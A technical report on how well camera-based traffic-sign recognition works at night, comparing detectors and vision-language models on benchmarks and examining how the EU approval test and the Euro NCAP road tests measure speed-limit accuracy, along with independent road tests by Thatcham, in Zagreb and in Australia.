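Even the 1.6-point gain probably overstates the benefit of enhancement. The team tried 25 combinations of γ and δ, which scored between 78.1% and 81.2%, and reported the best. The average over all 25 is 79.8%, just 0.2 points above the version with no enhancement. CNTSSS has only training and test images, so the team seems to have chosen the best combination using the test images. Some of the spread among the 25 must also be chance, because scores varied by up to 0.4 points either way when the team trained models five times on CCTSDB2021 from different random starting points.

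YOLO-LLTS beat its nearest rival on all four night sets. On real night images, its lead in mAP@50 was 1.3 points on CNTSSS and 1.8 on the night part of CCTSDB2021. The lead was larger on the two sets that CycleGAN generated from daytime pictures, at 2.7 points on TT100K-night and 7.5 on GTSDB-night. Generated night images lack real sensor noise, so an enhancement module has less noise to amplify. The 7.5-point lead is also the least certain, because GTSDB-night has 300 test images and 43 classes. At the dataset's average of 1.3 signs per image, each class has about nine signs, so a few signs can shift the score noticeably.

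### The same detectors on two datasets

Mishra and Lone trained both specialised detectors, and several others, on INTSD and on CNTSSS.

| Detector | Parameters | mAP@50 on INTSD | mAP@50 on CNTSSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8 | 11.1 million | 90.1% | not reported |
| YOLOv10-L | 25.8 million | 90.0% | 68.8% |
| YOLO-TS | 23.4 million | 90.8% | 76.5% |
| YOLO-LLTS | 9.9 million | 90.0% | 76.3% |
| LENS-Net | 11.2 million | 94.5% | 69.2% |

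On INTSD, YOLO-LLTS only matches an ordinary YOLOv8 despite its special features, and it is 3.6 points behind on the stricter measure that averages over overlaps from 50% to 95%. LENS-Net leads on INTSD but trails YOLO-LLTS by 7 points on CNTSSS. Each detector outperforms the other on the dataset its own designers built, as one would expect if teams tune their designs to their own images.

Sign size probably explains some of the reversal. YOLO-LLTS and YOLO-TS both use high-resolution feature maps, and on CNTSSS they lead the other two by about 7 points. Signs in CNTSSS average 31 by 19 pixels before the software shrinks the image. INTSD includes thousands of billboards and direction boards, and high-resolution maps should help less with those.

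LENS-Net's enhancement seems to have helped little on CNTSSS. Lin and colleagues measured 75.1% for YOLOv8-L on that dataset, and Mishra and Lone's results were 3 to 5 points lower than Lin's for the three networks that both teams tested. A plain YOLOv8-L would therefore have scored roughly 70 to 72% in Mishra and Lone's tests, slightly above LENS-Net. The comparison is rough, since YOLOv8-L has four times as many parameters as LENS-Net.

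### Night images as a remedy

In these experiments, changes of architecture improved results by at most 4 to 6 points. Adding night images to the training data usually helps much more. On the eight classes that INTSD shares with a daytime collection, training on night images as well as day images raised classification accuracy by 21 and 22 points for two networks, but by only 5 points for LENS-Net.

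When trained only on the daytime collection, LENS-Net scored 5.9% on night detection, compared with 5.3% for YOLO-TS, which has no enhancement step. Different cameras and roads probably account for much of the drop in performance, but LENS-Net's light-correction module did almost nothing to prevent it. The module learns its settings in training, and daytime images give it few chances to learn how to correct dark scenes. The artificial distortions used in training did not make up for this.

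Mishra and Lone also compared two ways of using the night images. One group of networks trained on day images plus an equal number of night images, and the other trained on INTSD's night images alone. Detection scores were within about half a point of each other. For classification, night images alone did better:

| Classifier | Day and night images | Night images only |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier network for Indian signs | 92.5% | 96.4% |
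| YOLO-TS | 93.9% | 96.9% |
| LENS-Net | 89.0% | 93.0% |

The networks trained only on night images may have done better because they saw more night images, or because the day images led the other networks to fit a different camera and different roads. The test contained only night scenes, so the result is not a reason to drop day images from a car's training set.

These gains come from adding night images to training sets that had none. Adding more should help less, as the scores of detectors trained on CCTSDB2021's few hundred night images suggested. A carmaker that already trains on millions of frames from its own cameras may therefore gain more from finer maps, or from collecting the scenes its system misses, than from more images of ordinary night streets.

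Artificial degradation is a cheaper way to vary the training data, and it adds no computing time in the car. Both LENS-Net and TS-1M use it. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* describes enlarging the TS-1M collection by about 30% with altered copies, of which 40% have changed brightness, contrast or colour and 20% have added blur or noise. Neither team's main results isolate the effect of the altered copies. The type of degradation matters, as AugMix's poor result in artificial rain showed. The physics suggests darkening the image, adding noise that depends on the remaining light, and adding smear of the length that the car's speed and the camera's exposure time would produce.

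Another approach trains a detector to ignore differences in lighting, so it needs no labelled night images. DAI-Net, which uses this approach, scored 87.2% on INTSD, 3 points below the plain YOLOv8. All the detectors were trained on INTSD's night images, so the comparison did not test DAI-Net's main advantage.

### General vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from a very large number of pictures paired with text. Its training data probably include some dark and blurred signs, and it may be able to interpret a sign without having been trained on labelled examples of it. CLIP, one of the simpler models, scores how well an image matches each caption in a list. Others, such as LLaVA, write their answers as text.

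Without further training, CLIP correctly named the sign in 6.6% of test images from TS-1M, which has 454 sign types, and LLaVA did so in 10.6%. LLaVA's test was strict because its answer had to match the sign's official name. After training on the dataset, both models exceeded 94%. The table gives accuracy on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels and the number of operations, in billions, needed to process one image.

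| Model, after training | Parameters | Operations (billions) | Accuracy on small signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3 | 2.5 million | 0.06 | 87.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 50 million | 8.7 | 90.9% |
| CLIP | 150 million | 39.7 | 93.1% |
| LLaVA | 7,063 million | 6,217 | 89.3% |

CLIP was the most accurate, but its macro-averaged recall was lower than ConvNeXt's (85.8% against 87.3%), so it did worse on some of the rarer signs. LLaVA gained 1.4 points over MobileNetV3 but used about 100,000 times as much computation. The set covers small signs of all kinds and has no separate score for night.

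INTSD tests such models on signs at night. BLIP, which has about 4 billion parameters, classified 69.9% of the cropped signs correctly after Mishra and Lone trained a small part of it. EfficientNet-B0, an ordinary image classifier with 4 million parameters, classified 89.1% correctly. It was slightly more accurate than LENS-Net's classifier, which combines a frozen CLIP with learned descriptions of a sign's shape and colour. LENS-Net had higher macro-averaged precision, at 85.1% against EfficientNet-B0's 81.7%.

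CLIP's broad training seems to help most when the training data has no night images. Among the networks trained only on daytime signs, LENS-Net's classifier was the most accurate at night, at 84% against 72% for the other two. Mishra and Lone likewise attribute LENS-Net's gains to CLIP's pretraining rather than to the complexity of the design.

Larger models do better without special training, but mostly on easier versions of the task. In *Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, multiple-choice questions about American signs. It answered 94.1% correctly on simulated scenes and 84.7% on 1,303 real photographs with varied lighting and partly hidden signs. Its score on simulated signs fell to 79.4% in a version much closer to what a car has to do, where the wrong options came from the same category as the right one, such as other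 speed limits.

*SignReasoner* (2026) gave models no answer options, and the best model without task-specific training, which had 78 billion parameters, correctly described 68% of complex signs such as direction and lane boards. *SignRAG* (Zhu, 2025) used one model to describe the sign in words, searched a database of official designs for the closest descriptions, and had a second model choose among them. It scored 95.6% on clean reference images and 82.5% on real road images. Adding a new sign design requires only a new database entry, which would have saved Valeo's engineers some work when Sweden redesigned its sign showing children. Newer general models would probably score higher on all these tests.

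The most direct comparison between day and night concerns traffic lights. *Beyond Scene Priors* (2026) describes a benchmark with 750 four-option questions about traffic lights by day and 750 at night.

| Model | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 97.9% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 96.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, trained on the benchmark | 97.4% | 83.1% |
| The team's own model, built on Qwen3-VL-4B | 99.3% | 86.9% |

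Training that included night questions did not change Qwen3-VL-4B's night score, in contrast to the large gains on INTSD. The night images may lack the necessary information, since a lamp that saturates the sensor looks white whatever its colour. The training may also have adjusted too little of the model. The team's own model, which gives more weight to the small patches of the image relevant to the question, gained nearly 4 points.

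The more serious problem is that these models can answer without usable visual information. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) reports that driving models often gave confident recommendations even when the researchers removed the image. With the image present, the models sometimes described hazards that were not there, such as a wet road. Such a model might answer "50" for an unreadable sign because the street looks like it is in a town. This guess would often be right, which would raise the model's benchmark score, but it would be wrong at road works, where the car most needs the sign.

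One way round this is to have a small detector read the signs. Schmidt and colleagues added a sign detector with 26 million parameters to two driving systems built on language models, and gave them its findings as short sentences about the speed limit or a stop sign. In simulated drives, the overall driving score rose from 40.4 to 43.4 out of 100 for one system and from 44.7 to 46.4 for the other. The second system completed more of its routes but scored slightly worse for collisions and broken rules (0.87, down from 0.90, where 1 is perfect), so the benefit is modest.

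### Speed and size

Lin and colleagues also timed their detector on two small Nvidia computers for vehicles and robots, the Jetson AGX Xavier and the newer Jetson AGX Orin. The table gives the time taken to process one 640 by 640 pixel image.

| Detector | Parameters | Xavier | Orin |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8-L | 43.6 million | 146 ms | 25 ms |
| YOLOv11-L | 25.3 million | 111 ms | 35 ms |
| YOLO-LLTS | 10.2 million | 139 ms | 45 ms |

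YOLO-LLTS has a quarter of YOLOv8-L's parameters but takes almost twice as long to run on the Orin. One reason is its finer feature maps, since a 160 by 160 grid has four times as many positions to process as an 80 by 80 grid. Parameter counts are a fair guide to memory use, though, and YOLO-LLTS needed at most 88 MB.

At 50 km/h, a car travels 0.6 m between images on the Orin and 1.9 m on the Xavier. These distances add up when a system requires successive frames to agree. The prototype that waits for 15 consistent frames would need about 2.1 seconds on the Xavier, during which the car would travel 29 m. The sign would therefore have to be legible from well beyond 30 m. At 30 m it is only about 33 pixels wide in the example camera, and smaller still after the image is shrunk.

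LENS-Net's detector is lightweight, but its classifier has 454 million parameters, which take about 1.8 GB at the usual four bytes each. Mishra and Lone measured speeds of 78 images a second for the detector and 64 for the classifier. A model the size of LLaVA would take about 14 GB even at two bytes per parameter, and a car could hardly run it on every frame. It could more plausibly be used to check a doubtful sign occasionally, or to label recorded drives for training a smaller network.

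### More light and other sensors

A better camera can raise the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of the image that reaches the software, which none of these methods does. With a read noise of 3 electrons, a lens that admits four times as much light raises a signal of 10 electrons to 40 and the SNR from 2.3 to 5.7. Flickering LED signs also call for the flicker-resistant sensors described earlier. A new sensor changes how signs look in the image, so the recogniser should be retrained on the sensor's output before anyone judges the benefit.

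Thermal and event cameras are less common than ordinary cameras and fail in different ways. A thermal camera records heat, so it works in complete darkness and oncoming headlights do not dazzle it. But the digits on a sign usually have nearly the same temperature as the background, so the sign can appear as a blank disc. An event camera records only changes in brightness at each pixel, with very fine timing, so it picks up the edges of the digits as the car moves, with much less smearing than in a long exposure. *UTA-Sign* uses the event signal to draw a sign's markings into the thermal video. The event camera still depends on light from the sign, so on an unlit road a sign with worn-out sheeting could remain a blank disc.

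## Official road tests of speed-limit recognition

A car must pass a road test of its speed-limit recognition before it can go on sale in the European Union, whatever detector, camera or map it uses. A test laboratory runs the test for the national authority that approves the car. The rule has applied to new types of car since July 2022 and to all new cars since July 2024. Euro NCAP, a European consumer programme that gives new cars star ratings, introduced its own, longer road test in 2026. Both tests include night driving, but a car that reads signs badly in the dark can do well in either.

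### The 400 km drive

The European Commission requires a drive of 400 km on public roads, along one continuous route that starts and ends at the same place. Urban roads, country roads and motorways (with similar fast roads) must each make up at least 25% of the distance, and at least 15% of it must be in darkness. The result is the car's distance-based accuracy:

distance-based accuracy = distance with the correct speed limit / total distance counted

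To pass, the car needs at least 90% over the whole drive and at least 80% on each type of road.

Racelogic's manual *ISA / SLIF Application* describes how testers record results on the company's equipment. The tester presses one on-screen button when the car gives the right speed limit and another when it gives the wrong one, and also enters the type of road and whether it is light or dark. The device keeps a running score.

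The manufacturer, the laboratory and the approval authority agree on the outline of the route. The laboratory may also accept the manufacturer's own data for parts of the test, and the regulation does not exclude the night driving from those parts.

The drive can stop early, at any point after 300 km, if the running score has varied by no more than 5% either way over the last 50 km. The score is an average since the start, so it changes slowly. If a car was right for the first 250 km and wrong for 15 of the next 50 km, its score would fall only from 100% to 95%.

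### How much a car can get wrong in the dark

A 400 km drive includes at least 60 km in the dark, and the 90% rule allows errors over 40 km. A car that makes no errors by day could therefore show the right limit for only 20 of 60 km at night and still pass.

Few cars are perfect by day, and every daytime error uses up some of the allowance. With 15% of the drive in darkness, the lowest night accuracy that still passes is:

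night accuracy = (90% − 85% × daytime accuracy) / 15%

| Daytime accuracy | Lowest night accuracy that passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 98% | 45% |
| 95% | 62% |
| 90% | 90% |

The better the car is by day, the worse it can be at night.

The 80% rule for each type of road gives some protection. If the drive is split equally between the three types, each covers 133 km and allows about 27 km of error. A laboratory that did all its night driving on country roads would then fail a car that was right for less than 56% of the night distance. But motorways can make up as much as 200 km of the route, which allows 40 km of error, and a laboratory could do all 60 km of night driving on them.

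These figures describe the limit the car displays, which may come from the map. Suppose a car's map alone gives the correct limit for 92% of the distance, and its camera raises this to 98% by day but reads nothing at night. The car is then right for 333 km by day and 55 km at night, so it scores 97%. If the camera never worked, the car would still score 92% and pass the drive.

The map can make up for camera errors only where it is up to date, and that may be true in fewer places as the car ages. The Commission requires the manufacturer to keep the car's accuracy at the required level for 14 years, but free map updates only have to last for seven. If the owner doesn't pay for updates after that, the car will rely more and more on the camera.

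### Three signs missing from the map

A separate test checks that a car does not rely on its map alone. The laboratory chooses at least three different speed-limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map, including at least one ordinary sign and one on an electronic display. On a public road, the laboratory has to put up signs that differ from the usual ones or temporarily alter the usual ones. The car passes each sign at a speed above the limit shown and must display the right number no later than two seconds after passing it, which is 28 m beyond the sign at 50 km/h. The car fails if it gets any sign wrong.

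This follows a principle in the regulation's preamble, where the European Commission wrote that real signs showing a number should always take precedence over other information in the car. The test is meant to ensure that cars recognise temporary signs, such as those at road works. A car can also pass without reading these signs itself, by using information that other vehicles share in real time.

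It is unclear how much the test shows about sign recognition at night. The Commission calls for testing "in all illumination conditions without direct blinding sunlight", with dipped headlights where appropriate. That could mean the laboratory must test by night as well as by day, or only that it may test in any light. The regulation sets no minimum number of night passes. With the laboratory's agreement, the manufacturer can replace the road test with an indoor procedure shown to be equivalent.

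Three signs are also a very small sample. A car that reads 80% of such signs at night has a 51% chance of reading all three. A laboratory would need 29 correct readings in a row to show with 95% confidence that a car reads more than 90% of them. The manufacturer uses documents to show compliance for all the other speed-limit signs in the EU's catalogue.

### Conditions outside the test

The performance requirements apply by day and by night, but only in reasonable conditions. The signs must meet national standards for design, size and position, and nothing may cover them. The driver must have a clear view of each sign for at least one second. The requirements do not apply in direct blinding sunlight, fog, heavy rain, snow or any other weather that makes signs harder to see. The failure warning has the same exception for sun glare.

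Signs with significant fading or reduced retroreflection are also outside the requirements, which matters mostly at night. The regulation sets no numerical limit for wear, so testers have to judge it. The total in the accuracy formula covers signs that meet the conditions and stretches where the national default limit applies. If a worn sign starts a 5 km stretch, testers can apparently leave out those 5 km, so failing to read the sign doesn't lower the car's measured accuracy.

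The one-second view also limits how many consistent frames designers can require before a system accepts a sign. With Lin and colleagues' detector on the slower of their two Nvidia computers, a rule that waits for 15 consistent frames would never accept a sign visible for only one second.

The Commission justifies the modest requirements on the grounds that the driver remains responsible for obeying the limit. Its preamble describes ISA as a "best-effort driver assistance system" and adds that the rules should not require it to interpret speed limits better than an average person can. This is a fair reason to exclude fog, in which drivers also struggle, but a weaker one for hardly testing ordinary darkness, which the rules include.

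### Euro NCAP's 2,000 km

Carmakers take part in Euro NCAP's ratings voluntarily. In *Euro NCAP* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, welcomed the programme's decision to check the accuracy of speed-limit information on real roads rather than only on a test track. The current rules are in Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (July 2026).

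| | EU approval | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 400 km, or just over 300 km if the score is stable | At least 2,000 km in three to five countries |
| Route | Agreed with the manufacturer | Euro NCAP's choice |
| Night driving | At least 15% | At least 10% |
| Motorways and similar roads | 25 to 50% | At least 60% |
| Distance-based accuracy | At least 90%, and 80% on each type of road | More than 80% |
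| Event-based accuracy | No requirement | More than "80 -10%" |
| Cost of a poor result | No approval | Loss of up to 4 points |

The longer route across several countries is an improvement because it exposes the car to more kinds of sign and makes it harder for the manufacturer to prepare for particular roads. For night driving, however, the test is weaker than the EU's. Only 200 km of a 2,000 km drive must be at night, and a car can be wrong for almost 400 km and still earn the points for distance. A car that is wrong for the whole night portion but makes no errors by day scores 90%. Any car that is right for more than 89% of its daytime distance earns these points whatever it does at night.

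Euro NCAP also counts all driving after sunset as night, although the first half-hour or so is still fairly light. A car at 110 km/h covers about 55 km in that time.

Urban roads also count for little, since they make up only 5% to 10% of the route in each country. A car could be wrong about the speed limit on all of them and still keep its distance points.

### Counting kilometres or counting changes

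Event-based accuracy, the share of counted events that the car handles correctly, corrects part of this problem because limits change more often in towns and at road works than on an open motorway. An event is a change in the legal limit or in the display, so a car that picks up a false limit from a side road loses marks even if it corrects itself 100 m later. Euro NCAP also counts it as an event when a car correctly ignores a sign meant only for snow or for another category of vehicle.

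The displayed speed limit has to change no more than two seconds before or after the legal limit changes. Euro NCAP prints the two seconds in square brackets, which often mark a provisional value.

Distance-based and event-based accuracy can differ widely. For example, a 400 km drive might include 100 changes of limit, 25 of them at the start of road works that are each 1 km long. A car that misses all 25 shows the wrong limit for 25 km, so its distance-based accuracy is about 94%, which easily meets the EU's overall requirement. Its event-based accuracy is at most 75%, and may be only 50% if the ends of the road works also count as misses. At those points the legal limit returns to the one the car is already showing, so the display doesn't change. Euro NCAP does not specify how to count this case.

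Conversely, a car that misses a single sign at the start of a 50 km stretch gets 99 of the 100 changes right but is wrong for an eighth of the distance. According to IOTA's *Regulatory gap affecting intelligent speed assist performance*, a British trade article, Thatcham criticises the EU's test because a score based on distance alone can hide poor performance where limits change.

The European Commission's draft regulation included a requirement based on counting events. ETSC asked for a stricter one in its *Response to the draft delegated act on Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA)*, but the final text has only the distance-based rule. In its memorandum on the regulation, the Commission noted that the consultation had raised questions about the required performance rates. The rates could be especially hard to meet for implicit signs, which set a limit without showing a number, as a town-name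 sign does in many countries. This objection may have been part of the reason the Commission dropped the event-based requirement.

In March 2025, the first version of Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025) set the threshold for events at more than 80%. Euro NCAP changed this to "> 80 -10%" in October 2025 and kept that wording in July 2026, without explaining it. It most likely means a target of 80% with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, so a car needs more than 70%. If the tolerance is instead 10% of 80, the car needs more than 72%. Either way, the car in the example that missed every road-works sign could earn full marks at 75%, which it could not have done under the first version.

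Event-based accuracy covers only the kinds of speed limit the manufacturer claims the car can handle. If the manufacturer does not claim that the car can read electronic signs, misreading them should not lower this score, although it still lowers the distance-based score.

Under both measures, a car that cannot read a sign on a dark stretch and shows "no speed limit available" loses the same distance as one that shows a wrong number. A guess from the map will often be right, so a manufacturer that wants a high score has a reason to make the car guess.

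### Points for cruise control

Accuracy earns up to 4 of the 20 points for speed assistance, 2 for each measure. A car that is right 99% of the time scores no higher for accuracy than one that is right 81% of the time. A car can earn 8 points if its adaptive cruise control adopts the recognised limit, or offers to adopt it, within five seconds of a change. A limiter that uses the recognised limit earns 5. The rules for the cruise-control and limiter points set no separate accuracy threshold.

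Recognition errors matter more in a car that adjusts its speed to the signs it reads, because it may act on a misread sign before the driver notices. If the car reads a 50 sign as an 80 and accelerates at 1 m/s², it reaches 80 km/h in about eight seconds. Euro NCAP lets the manufacturer decide whether the driver has to confirm the new speed first, which would give the driver a chance to catch the error.

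Published ratings have given buyers little information about how accurately cars recognise speed limits. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports that Euro NCAP, under its earlier rules, rated the speed assistance of both the MG ZS and the BMW 5 Series "adequate". In its assisted-driving rating for the MG ZS Hybrid, Euro NCAP explains that the car combines map data with its camera, but gives no accuracy figure for day or night.

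### The camera that records the test

Testers need to know the true limit at every point to score a drive. Euro NCAP's *On-Road Evaluation Sensing System & Guidance* (2026) tells them to mount a camera behind the windscreen that can legibly record signs 5 to 20 m ahead, by day and by night. A second camera films the dashboard.

The testers' forward camera has the same optical problems as the car's own camera. Its field of view may be as wide as 120°, and its images are usually 1,280 pixels wide. At that field of view and image width, a 0.6 m sign 20 m away is only about 11 pixels across. Euro NCAP warns that some cameras produce blurry images at night and tells testers to reduce their maximum speed if necessary.

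Driving more slowly makes the test easier for the car, because it reduces motion blur and gives the car more time to recognise each sign. A car that recognises signs well at 60 km/h on a dark road may do worse at 90 km/h, the usual driving speed there.

The reference camera may also miss worn signs, so the recordings could have the same gap as the night benchmarks. Analysts who rely on a recording would then not know that the limit had changed, although Euro NCAP assumes a perfect reference when it states its thresholds.

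### A separate score for night

Testers already have most of what they need to calculate night accuracy. Racelogic's device has a setting for daylight or darkness, and Euro NCAP's recordings include the time and position. A laboratory could report separate figures for day and night with almost no extra work.

Setting a pass mark for night would require more driving, because the current night drives are short. If the limit changes every 4 km on average, the EU's 60 km of darkness contains 15 changes. For a car whose true success rate is 80%, the measured rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so it could easily be 70% or 90%. Euro NCAP's 200 km would contain 50 changes and give a standard error of about 6 points. Reducing the error to 3 points would take about 180 changes, or about 700 km of night driving.

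A cheaper method would be to put up more unmapped signs on one dark stretch of road and drive past them repeatedly. This would also distinguish what the camera recognises from what the map supplies, which no amount of ordinary night driving does.

### Reviews and new rules

*Article 14 Review and reporting* (2020), part of the EU's General Safety Regulation, requires the European Commission to evaluate the accuracy and error rate of intelligent speed assistance (ISA) under real driving conditions. According to ETSC (2026), the Commission has committed to evaluating the regulation in 2027.

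The Commission also set a deadline of 31 December 2025 for assessing how well the different kinds of warning and speed control work. For this assessment, manufacturers must supply data on how often drivers switch ISA off, how long they leave it off and how often they override it. These data can show that drivers find a system annoying, but not whether misread signs are the cause, and they do not separate night from day.

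Changes to vehicle rules in 2026 have mostly concerned systems other than ISA. *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that the requirements that took effect on 7 July include emergency braking for pedestrians and cyclists and a warning for distracted drivers. The article lists no change to the ISA test.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed creating a category of small electric cars and freezing their safety standards for ten years, which ETSC (2026) opposes. The cars would still need ISA under the present rules, but if the Commission added a night requirement after its 2027 evaluation, they might not have to meet it until the freeze ended. In November 2026 three committees of the European Parliament backed a package that includes the new category, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December, according to The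 Brussels Times' *EU lawmakers back draft rules to boost electric cars and sharpen safety* (2026).

Regular inspections of older cars may change sooner. At present, an inspector can check ISA by looking at its failure warning light and, if the car allows it, reading out its software status. Neither check shows whether the camera can still read a sign through a scratched windscreen at night. ETSC's *Road Safety Priorities for the EU in 2026* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to add regular checks of the newer mandatory safety systems. In July 2026, the Parliament and the member states were about to begin negotiations on it.

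## Independent road tests of cars and prototype systems

Official ratings have told buyers little about how accurately a car shows the speed limit, so researchers, road operators and magazines have driven cars past signs and counted the mistakes. Most recorded the dashboard display on ordinary drives. The results are realistic, but it is hard to tell why a car was wrong. Very few testers have compared the same car by day and by night.

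### Three cars on British roads

The most informative recent test came from Thatcham in June 2026. Auto Express reports that its team drove an MG ZS, a Tesla Model Y and a BMW i5 on many kinds of road for more than three weeks, covering a little over 4,500 miles (7,200 km). The team calculated distance-based accuracy, which the EU uses, and event-based accuracy, for which they checked the display each time the limit changed. According to Autocar, they ignored delays of up to two seconds.

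| Car | Distance-based accuracy | Event-based accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | Nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

All three cars beat the EU's overall 90% requirement for distance, though the MG only narrowly did so. Yousif Al-Ani, Thatcham's chief engineer for driver assistance, told Auto Express that the minimum should probably be 90% of events, which only the BMW reached. Euro NCAP's current threshold of "80 -10%" is far more lenient. Whether that means 70% or 72%, the MG would earn full marks for accuracy if Thatcham and Euro NCAP count events in the same way.

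The gap between the two scores gives a rough idea of how long the mistakes lasted. If each wrong event starts one wrong stretch of road, then:

share of distance wrong = share of events wrong × average length of a mistake / average distance between events

The MG was wrong for 8.7% of the distance and 25.7% of the events, so its average mistake lasted about a third of the average distance between events. The fraction was about a sixth for the BMW and a ninth for the Tesla. If events were 2 km apart on average, the average mistake lasted some 700 m in the MG, 330 m in the BMW and 230 m in the Tesla. Many of the Tesla's mistakes were therefore probably late changes, or wrong limits on short stretches such as road works.

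Neither score measures the size of the errors. Al-Ani said that, when wrong, the Tesla was usually off by 10 mph, while the BMW, the most accurate of the three, was off by much more. All three cars also displayed limits that do not exist on British public roads, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. If a car's cruise control follows the displayed limit, such a reading could make it brake or accelerate suddenly.

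Awan (2026) reports in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that Al-Ani wants carmakers to filter out readings that are not legal speed limits in the country concerned. This simple filter would catch a reading of 100 where that is not a legal limit, but it would miss a 30 sign misread as 50.

Thatcham scored the number on the dashboard, which may have come from the map, so some of the mistakes may not be the failures to read road signs that Auto Express's headline describes. The impossible limits probably did come from the camera misreading a sign or reading something that was not a speed limit for that road, because a map is unlikely to list 100 mph for any British road. The Tesla's mistakes seem to have had at least two causes, since Al-Ani blamed weaker map data in the countryside and said LED speed-limit signs were also a problem. Flicker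 could explain the trouble with LED signs, although the press reports do not give the number of signs the car missed or the rate at which they pulsed.

Awan, Auto Express and Autocar do not report day and night results separately. Thatcham may not have driven far enough in the dark to compare the two precisely. If the three cars shared the distance equally, each covered about 2,400 km. With a change of speed limit every 4 km, each car met 600 changes. The standard error is then less than 2 percentage points, so chance does not explain the differences between the cars. But if a tenth of the driving was at night, each car met only 60 changes in the dark, and the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, enough to hide a moderate loss of accuracy.

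Shorter drives provide much weaker evidence. Under its earlier rules, Euro NCAP checked speed assistance on a drive of only 60 miles and then on a test track, according to Autocar. *Car ADAS megatest* (Gibson, 2026), published for Auto Express in November, tested seven big-selling cars. A Russian summary, *Эксперты испытали системы безопасности семи автомобилей на дорогах*, describes a route of about 60 km on city streets, country roads and motorways. The BMW iX3 got every change of limit right, the Volvo EX60 made one mistake, and the Leapmotor B10 was the least accurate. If the route had 20 changes, a car that normally gets 86% right would still have a 5% chance of getting them all right.

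### Seventeen cars on a campus in Zagreb

An older test came closer to testing the camera alone. For *Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (2021), Babić, Babić and colleagues put up new signs along a 1.2 km road on the University of Zagreb's campus and drove 17 cars past them at 40 to 60 km/h. They scored the cars on seven signs: speed limits of 50, 60, 90 and 100 km/h and three overtaking bans. No map would list a limit of 90 or 100 on a campus road, so a car that displayed one had almost certainly read the sign.

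The team tested only in sunshine, between 9 a.m. and 3 p.m. Of the 119 possible readings of unaltered signs, the cars got 73% right, displayed nothing for 22% and misread 5%. Seven cars never showed an overtaking ban, probably because their software does not display that type of sign. Those cars account for 21 of the 26 blanks, so most of the blanks are weak evidence about the cameras.

In the team's table of individual results, the cars read 58 of 68 speed limits correctly (85%), misread six and displayed nothing for four. Every car read the 50 correctly. Four of the six misreadings were of the 90, including one in which a car read it as 30.

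All six misreadings came from four of the 17 cars. A tester who picked three of the 17 at random would have had a 42% chance of choosing none of those four, and might have concluded that cars never misread a clean sign in sunshine. Thatcham's test of three cars carries the same kind of risk. Thatcham told Autocar that the systems in those three cars represent 10% of those in new cars, which leaves most of the market untested.

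Babić and colleagues then altered the signs and repeated the drives. Most of the changes resembled tampering, such as half-covering a sign or making a 60 look like an 80. But the team also covered the red rims with black paper, which is relevant to poor light because colour is one of the first things that noise hides. Four cars then displayed nothing. The other 13 read the speed limits about as well as before, so they apparently relied on shape or on the digits. A black rim only roughly imitates a red one in a noisy image, but the result suggests that some production cars depended on colour as heavily as the detector that found no signs in CURE-TSD's colourless videos.

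The drives past black-rimmed signs also show that misreadings can repeat. Three cars made five of the six misreadings of the original signs. They misread the 90 and the 100 again when the rims were black, and no other car misread a speed limit in that run. Random noise would not make the same cars misread the same signs twice, so a weakness in the software is a more likely cause. Combining more frames would probably not have helped these cars.

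The cars dated from 2014 to 2020, before the EU required speed assistance, so the 85% is a historical baseline and not an estimate for cars now on sale. Babić and colleagues call their test conditions a best case and expect recognition to be harder on real roads. They propose minimum recognition accuracies for daytime and for poor visibility, including night, rain and fog.

### Electronic signs in Australia and New Zealand

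Road agencies in Australia and New Zealand began testing earlier, because cars designed for other markets were arriving on their roads. Austroads' *Implications of Traffic Sign Recognition (TSR) Systems for Road Operators* (2018) describes trials on a test track and on roads in Sydney, Auckland and Melbourne. Five cars took part, according to Babić and colleagues. The trials found two problems that better night vision would not solve. Cars did not read the text that limits when a sign applies, and they sometimes picked up signs meant for an adjacent road, according to *Austroads Connected and Autonomous Vehicles Traffic Sign Recognition Trials* by Arup, the engineering firm that ran the trials.

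Chidambara Raj and colleagues write in their follow-up report that the cars' difficulty with electronic signs was among the most important findings. The 2018 project did not establish the cause, but it listed the refresh rate, uneven brightness of the pixels, the size and height of the sign, the angle of approach and the sign's power source as possible factors.

The toll-road operator Transurban collected far more observations on motorways, using cars that could partly steer themselves and control their speed. People in the cars noted how the systems reacted, and the testers checked these notes against video from inside and outside the cars.

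| Trial | Cars | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, 2017 | 12 | More than 6,500 |
| New South Wales | 10 | More than 4,100 |
| Queensland, 2018 | 7 | More than 4,100 |

The observations cover lane keeping as well as signs, so there are fewer sign readings than observations. In Victoria and New South Wales, some cars had more trouble with electronic speed signs than with ordinary ones. In Victoria the cars rarely read signs on tunnel walls correctly. Chidambara Raj and colleagues report that in Queensland the cars had difficulty identifying signs inside some tunnels and at their entrances.

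Flicker, the cause carmakers name most often, does not explain the tunnel results well. Cameras use longer exposures in tunnels than in daylight, which should reduce the effect of flicker. If flicker were the main problem, the cars should have read electronic signs better in tunnels than outside.

Trials on another Melbourne motorway, EastLink, also gave evidence against flicker as the cause. Dron (2018) reports that the cars had little trouble with fixed metal signs but struggled with electronic ones in the tunnels. ConnectEast, the motorway's operator, ran the trials and found no problem with the electronic signs' refresh rate.

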